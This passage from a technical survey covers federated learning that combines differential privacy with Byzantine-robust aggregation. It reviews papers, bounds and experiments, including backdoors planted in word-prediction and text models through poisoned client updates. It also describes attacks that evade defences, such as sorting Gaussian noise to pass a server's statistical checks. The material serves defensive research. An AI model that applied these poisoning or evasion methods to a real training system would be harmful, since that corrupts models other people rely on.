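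Both certificates are attractive because they cover every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The record-level certificate is narrower. It counts poisoned records instead of clients and assumes that attackers follow the training protocol and add the required privacy noise, so it covers label flipping but not a Byzantine client that sends an arbitrary update.

### Weak noise as a defence

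Several earlier defences also used clipping and noise, but without aiming for a privacy guarantee. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested client-level privacy against backdoors in a word-prediction model. Tight clipping and strong noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, therefore tried much less noise, which they called "weak" differential privacy. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, one of them an attacker. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Clipping updates to a length of at most 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, since about 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. Clipping at 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but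 adding a little Gaussian noise reduced the backdoor's success further. Sun and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the bound or the noise, and they pointed out that an attacker who designs the worst possible update within the bound might do better than the one they tested.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar result for handwritten characters, where clipping at 5 with weak noise cut backdoor accuracy to 16 per cent. The defence worked less well on text. On a collection of tweets, backdoor accuracy was about 43 per cent with clipping alone and 35 per cent with weak noise added. For a model trained on Reddit comments, three backdoors still had accuracies of 43 to 55 per cent under local privacy with ε = 1.7. Weak noise gave participants no reasonable privacy in these tests, so a system that needs both privacy and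 robustness cannot rely on it for both.

Later designs tried to set the amount of clipping and noise automatically. *FLAME* (2021) first groups similar updates, then lowers the clipping bound as honest updates shrink during training and estimates how much noise will remove a backdoor. Attackers also adapted, and *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a backdoor that changes only the parameters for rare words. Clipping and weak noise slowed this backdoor, but its final accuracy was nearly as high as without them. Even noise strong enough to harm the main task left the backdoor's accuracy at about 75 per cent.

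By 2026 the evidence no longer supported relying on noise alone to defend against backdoors. Li and colleagues found that noise added by the clients weakens a backdoor when there are few attackers, but when six of 30 clients were attackers on MNIST, the backdoor worked almost as well with the noise as without it. Several robust defences discarded honest and malicious updates at similar rates, which reduced accuracy without removing the backdoor.

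### What Gaussian noise does to a robust rule

A robust aggregation rule has to tolerate differences between honest clients' updates, and Gaussian noise makes those differences much larger. If each client adds noise with variance σ² to each of d coordinates, the average squared distance between an honest update and the honest mean grows by about dσ².

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that shows how much this matters. Suppose f of M clients are Byzantine. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates u₁, …, u_M and any group S of M − f clients,

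‖F(u₁, …, u_M) − ū_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖uₘ − ū_S‖² over the clients in S),

where ū_S is the average update of the group. The definition covers every group of that size because the server doesn't know which one is honest. For the honest group, it says that the rule's squared error is at most κ times the squared spread of the honest updates.

No rule can have κ below f/(M − 2f), which is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine clients among 100. The trimmed mean comes close to this bound, up to constant factors. For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, κ is at least on the order of 1, however small f is. Allouah and colleagues bring these rules near the optimum by replacing each update with the average of its M − f nearest neighbours before aggregation. But even a rule with the best possible κ has an error guarantee proportional to the spread.

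In a hypothetical system, 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, train a small model with 10,000 parameters. Each update is an average of example gradients clipped to length 1, and the squared spread of the honest updates is 0.5. Each client then adds noise with σ = 0.05 to each coordinate of its update. If the client averages 390 examples, this is about enough noise for record-level privacy with ε = 0.5 per round and δ = 0.00001. The noise adds 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 to the squared spread.

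| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared spread of honest updates | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Largest error allowed by κ = 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

The honest gradient before noise has length at most 1, so an error of 1.8 can reverse its direction. The definition therefore no longer guarantees that training makes progress. The noise left in the plain average of the 90 honest updates has length only √(25/90) ≈ 0.53.

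The table also shows that noise lets attackers move their updates further from the honest mean without standing out. Without noise, an A Little Is Enough attack with z = 1 places these updates about 0.7 away. With noise, they can be 5 away, and ten such updates shift even a plain average of all 100 by 0.5.

Adding clients doesn't solve the problem if the Byzantine proportion stays the same. The noise in the honest average shrinks as clients join, but κ depends on the proportion, so the robust rule's error allowance doesn't shrink.

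### The 2021 incompatibility result

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, were the first to study this conflict theoretically. They started from the type of condition described earlier for Krum, in which honest gradients may not stray too far from the true gradient. Let s² be the variance of an honest gradient due to random sampling, g the true gradient and b the number of examples in a batch. With example gradients clipped to length C, the condition becomes

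√(s² + 8dC² ln(1.25/δ)/(ε²b²)) ≤ k_F · ‖g‖,

where k_F depends on the aggregation rule and on M and f. The second term under the root is dσ², the noise that the privacy guarantee requires.

They analyzed minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the set of M − f updates with the smallest distance between its two most distant members. MDA has one of the largest known values of k_F, about 3.2 for 10 Byzantine clients among 100. In the example above, the left side of the condition is at least 5 and the right side is at most 3.2, so the condition fails. It could hold with batches of about 615 examples, but only if the sampling variance were zero and the true gradient were as long as clipping allows.

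The required batch size grows with √d. Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 examples, but that figure leaves out constants. Under their inequality, with ε = 0.5 per step and δ = 0.00001, the Byzantine proportion can be at most 1.8 per cent at that batch size, and tolerating 10 per cent would require batches of about 31,000 examples. For Krum and the median, the batch size must grow with √(Md), while for the trimmed mean it must grow with √d if the Byzantine proportion stays fixed.

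They also looked at strongly convex problems, which have a single minimum and curve upwards in every direction. For any rule that meets their resilience definition, they bound the training error after T steps by a constant times

d ln(1/δ) / (Tb²ε²).

Without privacy noise, the error falls as 1/T with no factor of d. The ε here applies to each step. If the total privacy loss is fixed, the ε for each step must shrink as T grows, roughly as 1/√T under advanced composition, so extra steps no longer help.

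The argument that the factor of d can occur uses a hypothetical rule that always returns one honest client's noisy gradient. This rule is a poor stand-in for one that averages many clients' gradients and so cancels much of the noise. Privacy alone also introduces a dependence on d, so the result doesn't isolate the harm from combining privacy with robustness.

Their experiment trained a 69-parameter model to recognize phishing websites, using 11 clients. In the attacked runs, five clients used either A Little Is Enough or inner-product manipulation against MDA. Batches of 10 were enough for ordinary training, but at that size noise was harmful even without an attack. With batches of 50, the model withstood either the noise or the attacks alone, but did noticeably worse with both. With batches of 500, it withstood both together.

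Even in this experiment, then, the two protections were compatible, though with a tradeoff. The theoretical condition is sufficient but not necessary for resilience, so when it fails, the proof no longer applies but the system may still be resilient. Guerraoui and colleagues call the conflict an antagonism that may be hard to resolve in practice, not a strict impossibility.

### The privacy, robustness and accuracy trilemma

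Two years later, four of the five researchers returned to the question with a better criterion. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, found how much error is unavoidable when a curious server may see every message. Each of M clients has n examples, and ε is the total record-level privacy loss over everything a client sends. G² limits how much the clients' data may differ: it is the largest allowed average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. With a Byzantine proportion β, the error in the final loss is at least of the order of

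d/(ε²Mn²) + β/(ε²n²) + βG²,

up to logarithmic factors.

The term d/(ε²Mn²) is the error that privacy adds when every client is honest. Allouah and colleagues derive it by supposing that all M clients hold the same dataset. The algorithm then queries that dataset M times, which weakens its privacy guarantee, and a known limit on the accuracy of private averages applies. The term shrinks as the number of clients grows, and faster as the number of examples per client, n, grows.

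The term βG² is the error that a robust method has even without privacy. It arises because an honest client with unusual data, such as a Welsh speaker's, can look exactly like an attacker. Adding more clients or training rounds does not remove it.

The middle term, β/(ε²n²), is the extra error from having both protections. Since any group of M − f clients might be the honest one, the algorithm has to work for all such groups. The proof uses a single parameter and fills f datasets with −1 and all but one of the rest with +1. To do well for every group, the algorithm must estimate the average of the remaining dataset, and that client's privacy limits how accurate the estimate can be.

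The middle term is f/d times the privacy term. For 10 Byzantine clients and the network of 1,663,370 parameters, that ratio is about 1/166,000. For a neural network, the unavoidable extra error from combining the protections is therefore tiny compared with the error that local privacy already adds. This greatly weakens the 2021 conclusion, but only for an algorithm that can reach the bound.

The theorem also covers only a squared-distance loss, and with 100 clients holding 1,000 examples each, it requires a total ε below about 0.007. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof would remove such restrictions but give a slightly weaker bound.

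### SAFE-DSHB and its aggregation rule

To match the lower bound, they designed SAFE-DSHB, short for Safe Distributed Stochastic Heavy Ball. Each round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to all clients.
2. Each honest client picks b of its n examples at random, computes a gradient for each, clips these gradients to length C and averages them.
3. The client adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate.
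4. It combines this noisy gradient g̃ with its previous message v and sends the result, a·v + (1 − a)·g̃, where a is between 0 and 1. This running average is called momentum.
5. The server aggregates the messages with a robust rule and moves the model a short step in the opposite direction.

Momentum does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the client computes it from gradients that are already noisy. It averages out some of the noise, which is drawn anew in each round, while the true gradient changes slowly. With a momentum coefficient of a = 0.9, the variance of the noise in a message eventually falls to about 5 per cent of its value in a single gradient. More rounds require more noise per round for the same total ε, so without this averaging, longer training would not help.

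The aggregation rule is called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For each group of M − f messages, it computes the variance in the direction in which the group varies most. It then averages the messages in the group for which this variance is smallest.

Measuring one direction at a time makes a great difference with Gaussian noise. In the example with 10,000 parameters, the noise added 25 to the total squared spread. But 90 honest messages can differ from their mean in at most 89 independent directions, and the noise divides almost evenly among them, with no direction getting more than about 0.33. SMEA has a guarantee like (f, κ)-robustness, except that the largest variance in one direction replaces the total spread. Its κ is

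4f/(M − f) · (1 + f/(M − 2f))²,

or 0.56 in the example. The squared error due to noise is then at most about 0.56 × 0.33 ≈ 0.19, which is a distance of 0.43. The best possible guarantee based on total spread allowed 1.8. SMEA's allowance is even below the 0.53 of noise in the honest average.

For rules such as the median, the middle term of the available upper bound has an extra factor of d. This makes it about f times as large as the privacy term, so the error from combining the protections dominates again.

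SMEA is far too slow for most uses. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, there are about 17 trillion groups to check, and the number grows exponentially with f. Allouah and colleagues also count d³ operations per group. A server could avoid most of those operations by working with the inner products between messages, but it would still have to check every group. Allouah and colleagues tested SMEA only in small experiments and left a faster version to future work.

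For smooth, strongly convex problems, the error of SAFE-DSHB with SMEA matches the lower bound except for a factor of ln(1/δ) in the privacy term, which is about 11.5 for δ = 0.00001. Allouah and colleagues think the lower bound, rather than the algorithm's error, can be improved. Training a neural network is generally not a strongly convex problem. SAFE-DSHB has a convergence guarantee for this case too, but no matching lower bound shows that it is the best possible.

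The trilemma depends on the server being curious. Allouah and colleagues cite work on estimating averages with a trusted server, where privacy and robustness help each other. This is consistent with the e^(kε) bound and with the noise being added at a different point. A trusted server can examine the updates before adding noise, so the dσ² term doesn't add to the spread that its robust rule has to tolerate.

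### Weaker assumptions since 2023

SAFE-DSHB's convergence proof assumes that every example's gradient has length at most C, whatever the model's parameters. Under this assumption clipping never changes a gradient, which simplifies the proof but ignores the distortion that clipping causes in practice. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit with distance from the minimum.

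Other attempts rely on different assumptions that are also hard to meet. Islamov and colleagues list a 2023 method that needs a non-private dataset on the server. They also list DP-BREM, a 2025 method for central privacy that assumes clients' momentum messages are independent and identically distributed. Clients with different data violate that assumption, and Islamov and colleagues argue that the assumption explains why DP-BREM's claimed error is below a proven lower bound. When the trilemma result appeared, methods based on randomized one-bit reports had guarantees only for the privacy loss per step.

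Their own algorithm, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, drops the assumptions of bounded gradients and strong convexity while keeping local privacy. It assumes instead that gradients change smoothly with the parameters and that sampling errors are rarely very large, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than only on average. The published experiments use only small networks on MNIST, so they don't show how the method performs at the model sizes where dσ² causes the most trouble.

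## Robust aggregation of clipped and noised updates

In most systems that combine privacy with Byzantine robustness, as in SAFE-DSHB, clients apply clipping and momentum, the server applies a robust rule, and noise is added for privacy. The systems differ mainly in where the noise is added. A client can add it before averaging over time, as in SAFE-DSHB, or afterwards, or leave it to a trusted server. This choice determines how much noise the robust rule has to tolerate.

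### Averaging each client over time

A server that looks at one round at a time has little chance of catching A Little Is Enough, because the attackers stay within the spread of the honest updates. Momentum narrows that spread. With a momentum coefficient a, the gradient from s rounds ago has weight (1 − a)aˢ in a client's message. If the random errors of different rounds are independent, the variance of the message is the variance of one gradient times the sum of the squared weights:

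(1 − a)² · (1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = (1 − a)/(1 + a).

For a = 0.9, this gives the 5 per cent mentioned earlier for SAFE-DSHB, so the standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of its original value. A shift that an attacker repeats every round does not shrink, because the weights themselves add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the attackers sent −0.2 for one parameter, one standard deviation (0.3) below the honest mean of 0.1. After a few dozen rounds of momentum, the honest standard deviation is about 0.07, so −0.2 is more than four standard deviations from the mean. Attackers who know this can send 0.03 instead, but then they shift the parameter by only 0.07 rather than 0.3.

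Momentum reduces only errors that change from round to round. A Welsh speaker's phone sends an unusual update every round, so averaging leaves it just as unusual. Momentum also mixes in gradients from older versions of the model. With a = 0.99, the honest standard deviation falls to 7 per cent, but the message then reflects roughly the last 100 rounds and adjusts slowly when the model changes.

### Testing messages against the known noise

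*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the clients' noise to detect attackers, although this noise normally makes the server's task harder. The server has the distribution from which every honest client should draw its noise, so it can reject messages that are inconsistent with that distribution.

Clients in this system do not trust the server with their data, and each adds enough noise for record-level privacy. The attackers may know the protocol and everything the honest clients hold and send. The server must have a few labelled examples that the attackers never see (two per class, so 20 for handwritten digits) and a lower bound on the number of honest clients, neither of which most robust rules need.

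In each round, an honest client does the following:

1. It draws a small batch, typically 8 or 16 examples, and computes a gradient for each.
2. It combines each gradient with momentum and scales the result to a length of exactly 1.
3. It adds up these vectors, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, divides by the batch size and sends the result.

Scaling each example's gradient to length 1 replaces clipping, so there is no clipping bound to choose. It also distorts the average, because an example with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a large gradient. The convergence theorem, which covers a single honest client, allows a remaining gradient of up to eight times the sampling error, however long training lasts.

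The batches are kept small so that the noise is much larger than the gradients. With 16 examples, σ = 1 and a network of 1,663,370 parameters, the gradients add up to a vector of length 16 at most, while the noise has a length of about 1,290. An honest client's message therefore looks almost exactly like pure noise. The gradient signal emerges only when the server averages messages from many clients over many rounds.

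The server first undoes the division by the batch size and checks each message's squared length. The squared length of a vector of d Gaussian numbers varies little relative to its mean, so the server accepts only values within three standard deviations of that mean, from σ²d − 3σ²√(2d) to σ²d + 3σ²√(2d). For this network, the length must be within about 0.16 per cent of the expected length. A second check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the distribution of the coordinates with a Gaussian distribution. The share of coordinates below any given value may differ from the expected share by only about 0.1 percentage points for a network of this size. The server replaces messages that fail either check with zero. Because the second check uses a 5 per cent significance level, it also discards about one honest message in 20.

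These checks stop enlarged sign-flipping. They should also stop the attack that Qi and colleagues describe, in which attackers scale up noise-free gradients to the length of honest messages, because a gradient's coordinates rarely follow a bell curve without added noise.

But both checks ignore the order of the coordinates, and an attacker can exploit this by sorting. The attacker draws d Gaussian numbers and puts the largest where the desired update has its largest value, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. Xiang and colleagues argue that finding a harmful order would mean searching through d! possibilities, but sorting avoids that search and takes seconds at most for a million parameters. The result passes both checks as easily as honest noise does, and no other order of the same numbers points closer to the attacker's chosen direction. Its norm is about 80 times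 that of the useful part of an honest message.

The server's own examples must then provide the protection. The server computes a gradient on them and scores each message by its inner product with that gradient. Assuming that h clients are honest, it averages the h highest scores, sets every score below this average to zero, and adds the remaining scores to a running total for each client. It uses only the messages of the h clients with the highest totals. As with momentum, a persistent attack becomes easier to detect over time, because a client whose messages keep pointing the wrong way never builds up a high total. An attacker could still do damage in directions that barely affect the inner product.

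The proof that honest clients score well is weak. It shows that the expected inner product of an honest message with the true gradient is at least one third of the true gradient's length, minus 8/3 of the typical distance between one example's gradient and the true gradient. This bound is positive only if the true gradient is more than eight times as long as that distance. Xiang and colleagues expect this early in training, but it becomes less likely as the model improves and the true gradient shrinks. For label flipping, they assume without proof that attackers do not score above zero on average.

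Xiang and colleagues report that the system works with up to 90 per cent Byzantine clients, provided that about 10 to 20 clients are honest. A median or trimmed mean cannot work once attackers are in the majority, because the messages do not show which group is honest. Here the server uses its own examples to tell them apart. The system addresses only attacks that reduce accuracy, leaving backdoors to future work. A backdoor client would be harder to catch, because its update usually improves the model on ordinary examples and would therefore score well.

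### Adding noise after the robust rule

*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) applies the robust rule to client messages that contain no noise. The system is meant for organizations such as hospitals, each of which holds many people's records. It provides record-level privacy against the other participants and anyone who sees the model, but the server has to be trustworthy because it sees the noiseless messages.

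Such a server could take the median of the messages and then add noise, but the median has high sensitivity. If the values are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, changing the 5 to 4 moves the median by 1 and the average by only 0.2. With more clients, one value moves the average less and less, while it may still move the median by 1. Gu and colleagues therefore use centred clipping, a robust rule based on an average, which they take from a 2021 method called Learning from History. One round works as follows:

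1. Each client clips the gradient of every example in its batch to length R, averages these gradients and updates its momentum.
2. The server picks clients at random, and they send their momentum.
3. The server subtracts its previous aggregate v from each message and clips the difference to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped differences, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the number of messages and adds the result to v. The model then takes a step in the direction opposite to the new v.

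If M clients take part, a Byzantine client can move the aggregate by at most C/M per round. A single record can change an honest client's message by at most R divided by the expected batch size, even if the record is in every batch, because the momentum weights sum to at most 1. The server therefore needs much less noise to hide a record than to hide a whole client.

The convergence bounds show the benefit of adding noise last, because the noise then adds to the attackers' effect instead of multiplying it. Let s be the spread of the honest gradients, N = √d·σ the typical length of the noise and f the number of Byzantine clients. Apart from constants and sampling rates, the bound is proportional to (s + N)·√(1 + f) if each client adds noise before momentum, and to s·√(1 + f + N) if the server adds it at the end. For s = 1, N = 25 and f = 10, these expressions equal 86 and 6, compared with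 3.3 without noise.

This proof uses the assumption of identically distributed momentum messages that Islamov and colleagues criticize. The privacy proof also has a gap. Random batches normally strengthen privacy, because a record outside the batch cannot leak in that round, and DP-BREM's privacy accounting includes this benefit in full. But with momentum, a record continues to affect the client's messages in later rounds. If each batch contains a tenth of a client's data, a record has a 90 per cent chance of entering at least one of 22 batches. The ε that Gu and colleagues state for DP-BREM may therefore be too low. They raise the same objection to counting the random choice of clients as protection in a design with client noise.

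The DP-BREM experiments used 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 400 on FEMNIST, with uneven data and a stated total ε of 3 or 4 in the main comparison. The attacks were label flipping, A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation and "manipulating the Byzantine", an optimized attack that stays close to the honest updates to avoid detection. DP-BREM generally lost the least accuracy as the number of attackers grew. The same method with noise added by the clients deteriorated sharply, and the median with noise added by the server was inaccurate even without attackers. On FEMNIST at ε = 2, however, plain averaging of clipped updates did better than DP-BREM.

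The clipping bound C has a large effect. The table gives DP-BREM's accuracy on FEMNIST at ε = 4.

| Attack | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Inner-product manipulation, 10% Byzantine | 40.7% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| Inner-product manipulation, 20% Byzantine | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Manipulating the Byzantine, 10% Byzantine | 59.1% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
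| Manipulating the Byzantine, 20% Byzantine | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

The clipping bound that works best against one attack can fail against another. With 20 per cent Byzantine clients, C = 0.5 gives the best accuracy against the optimized attack but almost none under inner-product manipulation. If the attack is not known in advance, C = 2 would be the best choice, although accuracy still falls by up to 19 percentage points compared with no attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 20 per cent of clients using the optimized attack reduced accuracy from 50.3 to 25.5 per cent. Using a random 40 per cent of clients in each round raised it to 32.8 per cent.

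DP-BREM+ uses cryptography to avoid relying on a trusted server, as long as malicious clients are in the minority. Each client clips its difference from the public aggregate v and splits the result into secret shares for the other clients, along with a proof that its length is at most C. The other clients check the proof without seeing the numbers, and the protocol excludes any client whose proof fails. The clients also generate the Gaussian noise together from random bits, so that no one knows or controls it, and the server receives only the noisy sum. Centred clipping suits this protocol because the clients only have to check a length, whereas a median would require comparing secret numbers.

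The work per client grows with the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the size of the model. For 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and a network of 1,663,370 parameters, the product of these three numbers is about 1.7 billion per round, before constant factors. Gu and colleagues did not run the cryptographic part because it would not change the accuracy. The 8 to 16 per cent extra running time they report is for DP-BREM with a trusted server.

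### Clipping changes instead of gradients

In Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, which Islamov and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, the clients again add the noise. The method also deals with the distortion that clipping causes.

Suppose two honest clients have gradients of 5 and −1, and the clipping bound is 1. They send 1 and −1, the average is zero, and training stops even though the true average is 2. In Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, each client instead keeps an estimate of its gradient, starting at zero, and sends the clipped difference between its gradient and this estimate. The second client's estimate reaches −1 in the first round. The first client's estimate grows by 1 per round and reaches 5 after five rounds, and from then on the average of the estimates is 2.

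The actual algorithm moves the estimates more slowly and adds noise:

1. Each client updates its momentum with a new gradient.
2. It subtracts its estimate from the momentum, clips the difference to length τ, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result.
3. It adds a small fraction of the clipped difference, without the noise, to its estimate.
4. The server adds the same fraction of the noisy message to its own copy of that client's estimate.
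5. The server applies a robust rule to the copies of all clients' estimates and uses the result to update the model.

The fraction in steps 3 and 4 is the second of the two momentum mechanisms in the algorithm's name. The server's copy accumulates the noise of every round, and the small fraction slows this accumulation. If the fraction is 0.01, the accumulated noise after 1,000 rounds has about 0.3 times the standard deviation of the noise in one message. However, a small fraction also makes the estimates follow the gradients slowly.

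The privacy guarantee is at record level and covers all rounds. The attackers must be fewer than half the clients, but may see everyone's messages. The clients' gradients may differ by any finite amount, and the proof uses the size of this difference only at the start of training, whereas earlier proofs typically require a limit on it throughout. For G honest clients and a rule that is (f, κ)-robust, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of R + R^(2/3), times a constant that depends on the starting point, where

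R = √d/(ε√G) + √(κd)/ε + √κ.

The first term comes from privacy, the last from the attackers, and the middle one from both. Islamov and colleagues call the analysis essentially tight because the bound resembles the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues. But the middle term of that lower bound does not contain d, so the proof leaves the same gap that existed for SAFE-DSHB with rules such as the median.

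For large networks, the guarantee is so weak that an algorithm that never changed the model would satisfy it. With 20 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, ε = 3 and 1,663,370 parameters, the first term is 96 and the second is at least 248. The constant is at least about half the largest squared gradient that the assumptions allow at the start of training. The case for using the method on neural networks therefore depends on experiments.

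In one of these experiments, Islamov and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 25 clients and let the Byzantine ones flip labels. They compared Byz-Clip21-SGD2M with SAFE-DSHB and with clipped stochastic gradient descent, which has neither momentum nor estimates. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, with total ε from 3 to 23. All three methods averaged each message with its nearest neighbours and then took the coordinate-wise median. Accuracy fell for all methods as the number of attackers grew, but Byz-Clip21-SGD2M was usually the most accurate, in most settings by a substantial margin. In a second experiment, 20 honest clients faced attackers who sent −10 times the average honest message, and Byz-Clip21-SGD2M matched or beat the other two methods.

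The privacy in these tests was weak. At ε = 23, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 10 billion. The noise was also smaller than the stated privacy values require. In the worst case, one record could reverse a clipped message, and exact accounting for Gaussian noise then gives a total ε of about 9 for experiments that state 3.

The comparison also put SAFE-DSHB at a disadvantage. Islamov and colleagues clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, to match their theory's assumptions. They also did not count the privacy benefit of random batches. With 32 examples per batch, clipping each example's gradient reduces one record's influence 32-fold, so the original SAFE-DSHB needs far less noise.

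When they restored both features for all three methods and tested ε from 0.1 to 3, the results were mixed. On the fully connected network with 10 attackers, their method was clearly ahead at ε = 0.3, 1 and 3 but behind at 0.1. The differences were mostly small with 1 or 5 attackers and on the convolutional network. They found no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The version of their algorithm in this comparison, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M+, has no convergence proof.

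### Shortening messages by random projection

All the systems described so far send one full-precision number per parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Variance Reduction and Differential Privacy* (Zhang and Hu, 2023) sends only the largest entries of each update and combines this with momentum and privacy noise, but gives no convergence proof. *FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025) instead replaces the d numbers of an update with k random combinations of them. The general framework is called Fed-DPRoC, and the paper's version of it is called RobAJoL.

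RobAJoL's clients clip, add noise and apply momentum as in SAFE-DSHB, with record-level privacy against a curious server. They multiply the result by a k × d matrix that all clients share. This compression does not weaken privacy, because it comes after the noise. The server applies a robust rule to the compressed vectors and multiplies the outcome by the transposed matrix to return to d dimensions.

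The matrix assigns each parameter to a random bucket with a random sign and sums the signed values in each bucket. Suppose an update is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2), the first and third parameters share one bucket, the second and fourth share another, and only the third has a minus sign. The client sends 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. To decompress, the server copies each bucket's sum back to its parameters and applies their signs, which gives (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This is far from the original update, but the expected value over all random assignments equals the original. Xia and colleagues average over ten such assignments.

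Random projections approximately preserve distances, even though they mix the coordinates. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, any finite set of vectors can be mapped to k dimensions so that every pairwise distance changes by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η. The required k depends on η and the logarithm of the number of vectors, but not on the original dimension d.

This is enough for the robust rule to work on the short vectors. If two honest updates are 1 apart, a false one is 5 away and η is 0.1, then after projection the honest updates are at most 1.1 apart and the false one is at least 4.5 away, so it is still an outlier under a rule such as Krum. More generally, the squared spread of the honest vectors limits the error of an (f, κ)-robust rule. Projection increases that squared spread by a factor of at most (1 + η)², so the server's estimate of the projected honest average is almost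 as reliable as before.

Xia and colleagues call a compression method "robust-compatible" if the whole sequence of compression, robust aggregation and decompression satisfies the same robustness criterion as the rule alone. They claim that random projection has this property, with κ replaced by

κ′ = (1 + η)⁴κ + e,

where e is the squared decompression error of the honest average divided by the squared spread of the honest updates.

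This claim does not hold with decompression. (f, κ)-robustness requires a single κ for all possible updates. If all honest clients send the same update, their spread is zero, so the server must recover that update exactly. In the example above, it would get (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2). Xia and colleagues note that e grows as the honest updates become more alike, but the definition does not allow κ′ to grow without limit.

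The factor (1 + η)⁴ is also too small, because decompression can lengthen a vector by more than the assumed factor of 1 + η. Every column of the matrix has length 1, so its squared entries add up to d. The short vector has only k dimensions, so decompression multiplies the squared length by d/k on average over all directions. If messages are a tenth of their original size, an error that attackers cause in the short vector typically becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as long in the model.

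RobAJoL's convergence theorem relies on κ′, so it has these problems too. Like SAFE-DSHB's theorem, it also assumes bounded gradients. RobAJoL may still work well, because the decompression error, like privacy noise, has zero mean and can partly cancel over many rounds.

Xia and colleagues tested it with 15 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, and unevenly divided data. The table gives the accuracy with the trimmed mean. The compression rate, d/k, is 10 in both Fashion-MNIST columns. Min-Max and Min-Sum are optimized attacks that craft updates as far from the honest average as possible while keeping their distances to honest updates within the range found among honest updates. The first row shows federated averaging with the same noise and compression but no attackers.

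| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, weak noise | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 4.5 | CIFAR-10, rate 10 | CIFAR-10, rate 30 | CIFAR-10, rate 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 62.2% | 61.7% |
| Label flipping | 83.6% | 60.3% | 59.6% | 58.7% | 57.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 83.2% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 61.9% | 60.3% |
| Sign-flipping | 82.4% | 72.9% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 57.6% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 83.6% | 73.6% | 62.4% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
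| Min-Max | 83.6% | 73.4% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Min-Sum | 75.7% | 74.7% | 56.1% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

Raising the compression rate from 10 to 50 reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points, whatever the attack. At 32 bits per number, rate 30 uses about one bit per parameter, and rate 50 uses 0.64 bits. Krum and the median gave results within two points of the trimmed mean.

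On CIFAR-10, however, ε was above 300, which gives no meaningful protection. Only the Fashion-MNIST test, at ε = 4.5, had a reasonable guarantee. In that test, label flipping lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, compared with 0.4 under weak noise. This fits the theory that noise from the clients weakens a robust rule, but the effect depends on the attack, since Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 8.3 points under weak noise and 1.1 under strong noise.

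Under the six attacks, sending only the largest tenth of the entries gave CIFAR-10 accuracy 4.7 to 8.5 points lower than random projection at the same nominal rate. The gap was already 4.2 points without attackers, so most of it is unrelated to robustness.

### Do sign-based schemes lack a robust rule?

Xia and colleagues present random projection as an improvement on private schemes that reduce each number to its sign or to three levels. They argue that these schemes offer weaker guarantees against malicious clients because they compress too aggressively and lack specific robust aggregation rules.

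The criticism of robust rules does not hold for schemes that use a majority vote. When every message entry is +1 or −1 and the number of clients is odd, the majority vote in each coordinate equals the median. The proof that the coordinate-wise median is (f, κ)-robust therefore also covers the majority vote, as long as the quantity of interest is the average of the honest clients' signs.

The guarantee does not extend to the average of the original updates. If every honest client holds (0.1, 5), the vote returns (1, 1), which points in a very different direction. Deterministic signs are therefore not robust-compatible in the sense of Xia and colleagues. Random projection also fails this test, even when the honest updates are identical. Both fail because compression discards information that the server cannot recover, but the projection is right on average, while the error from deterministic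 signs is systematic.

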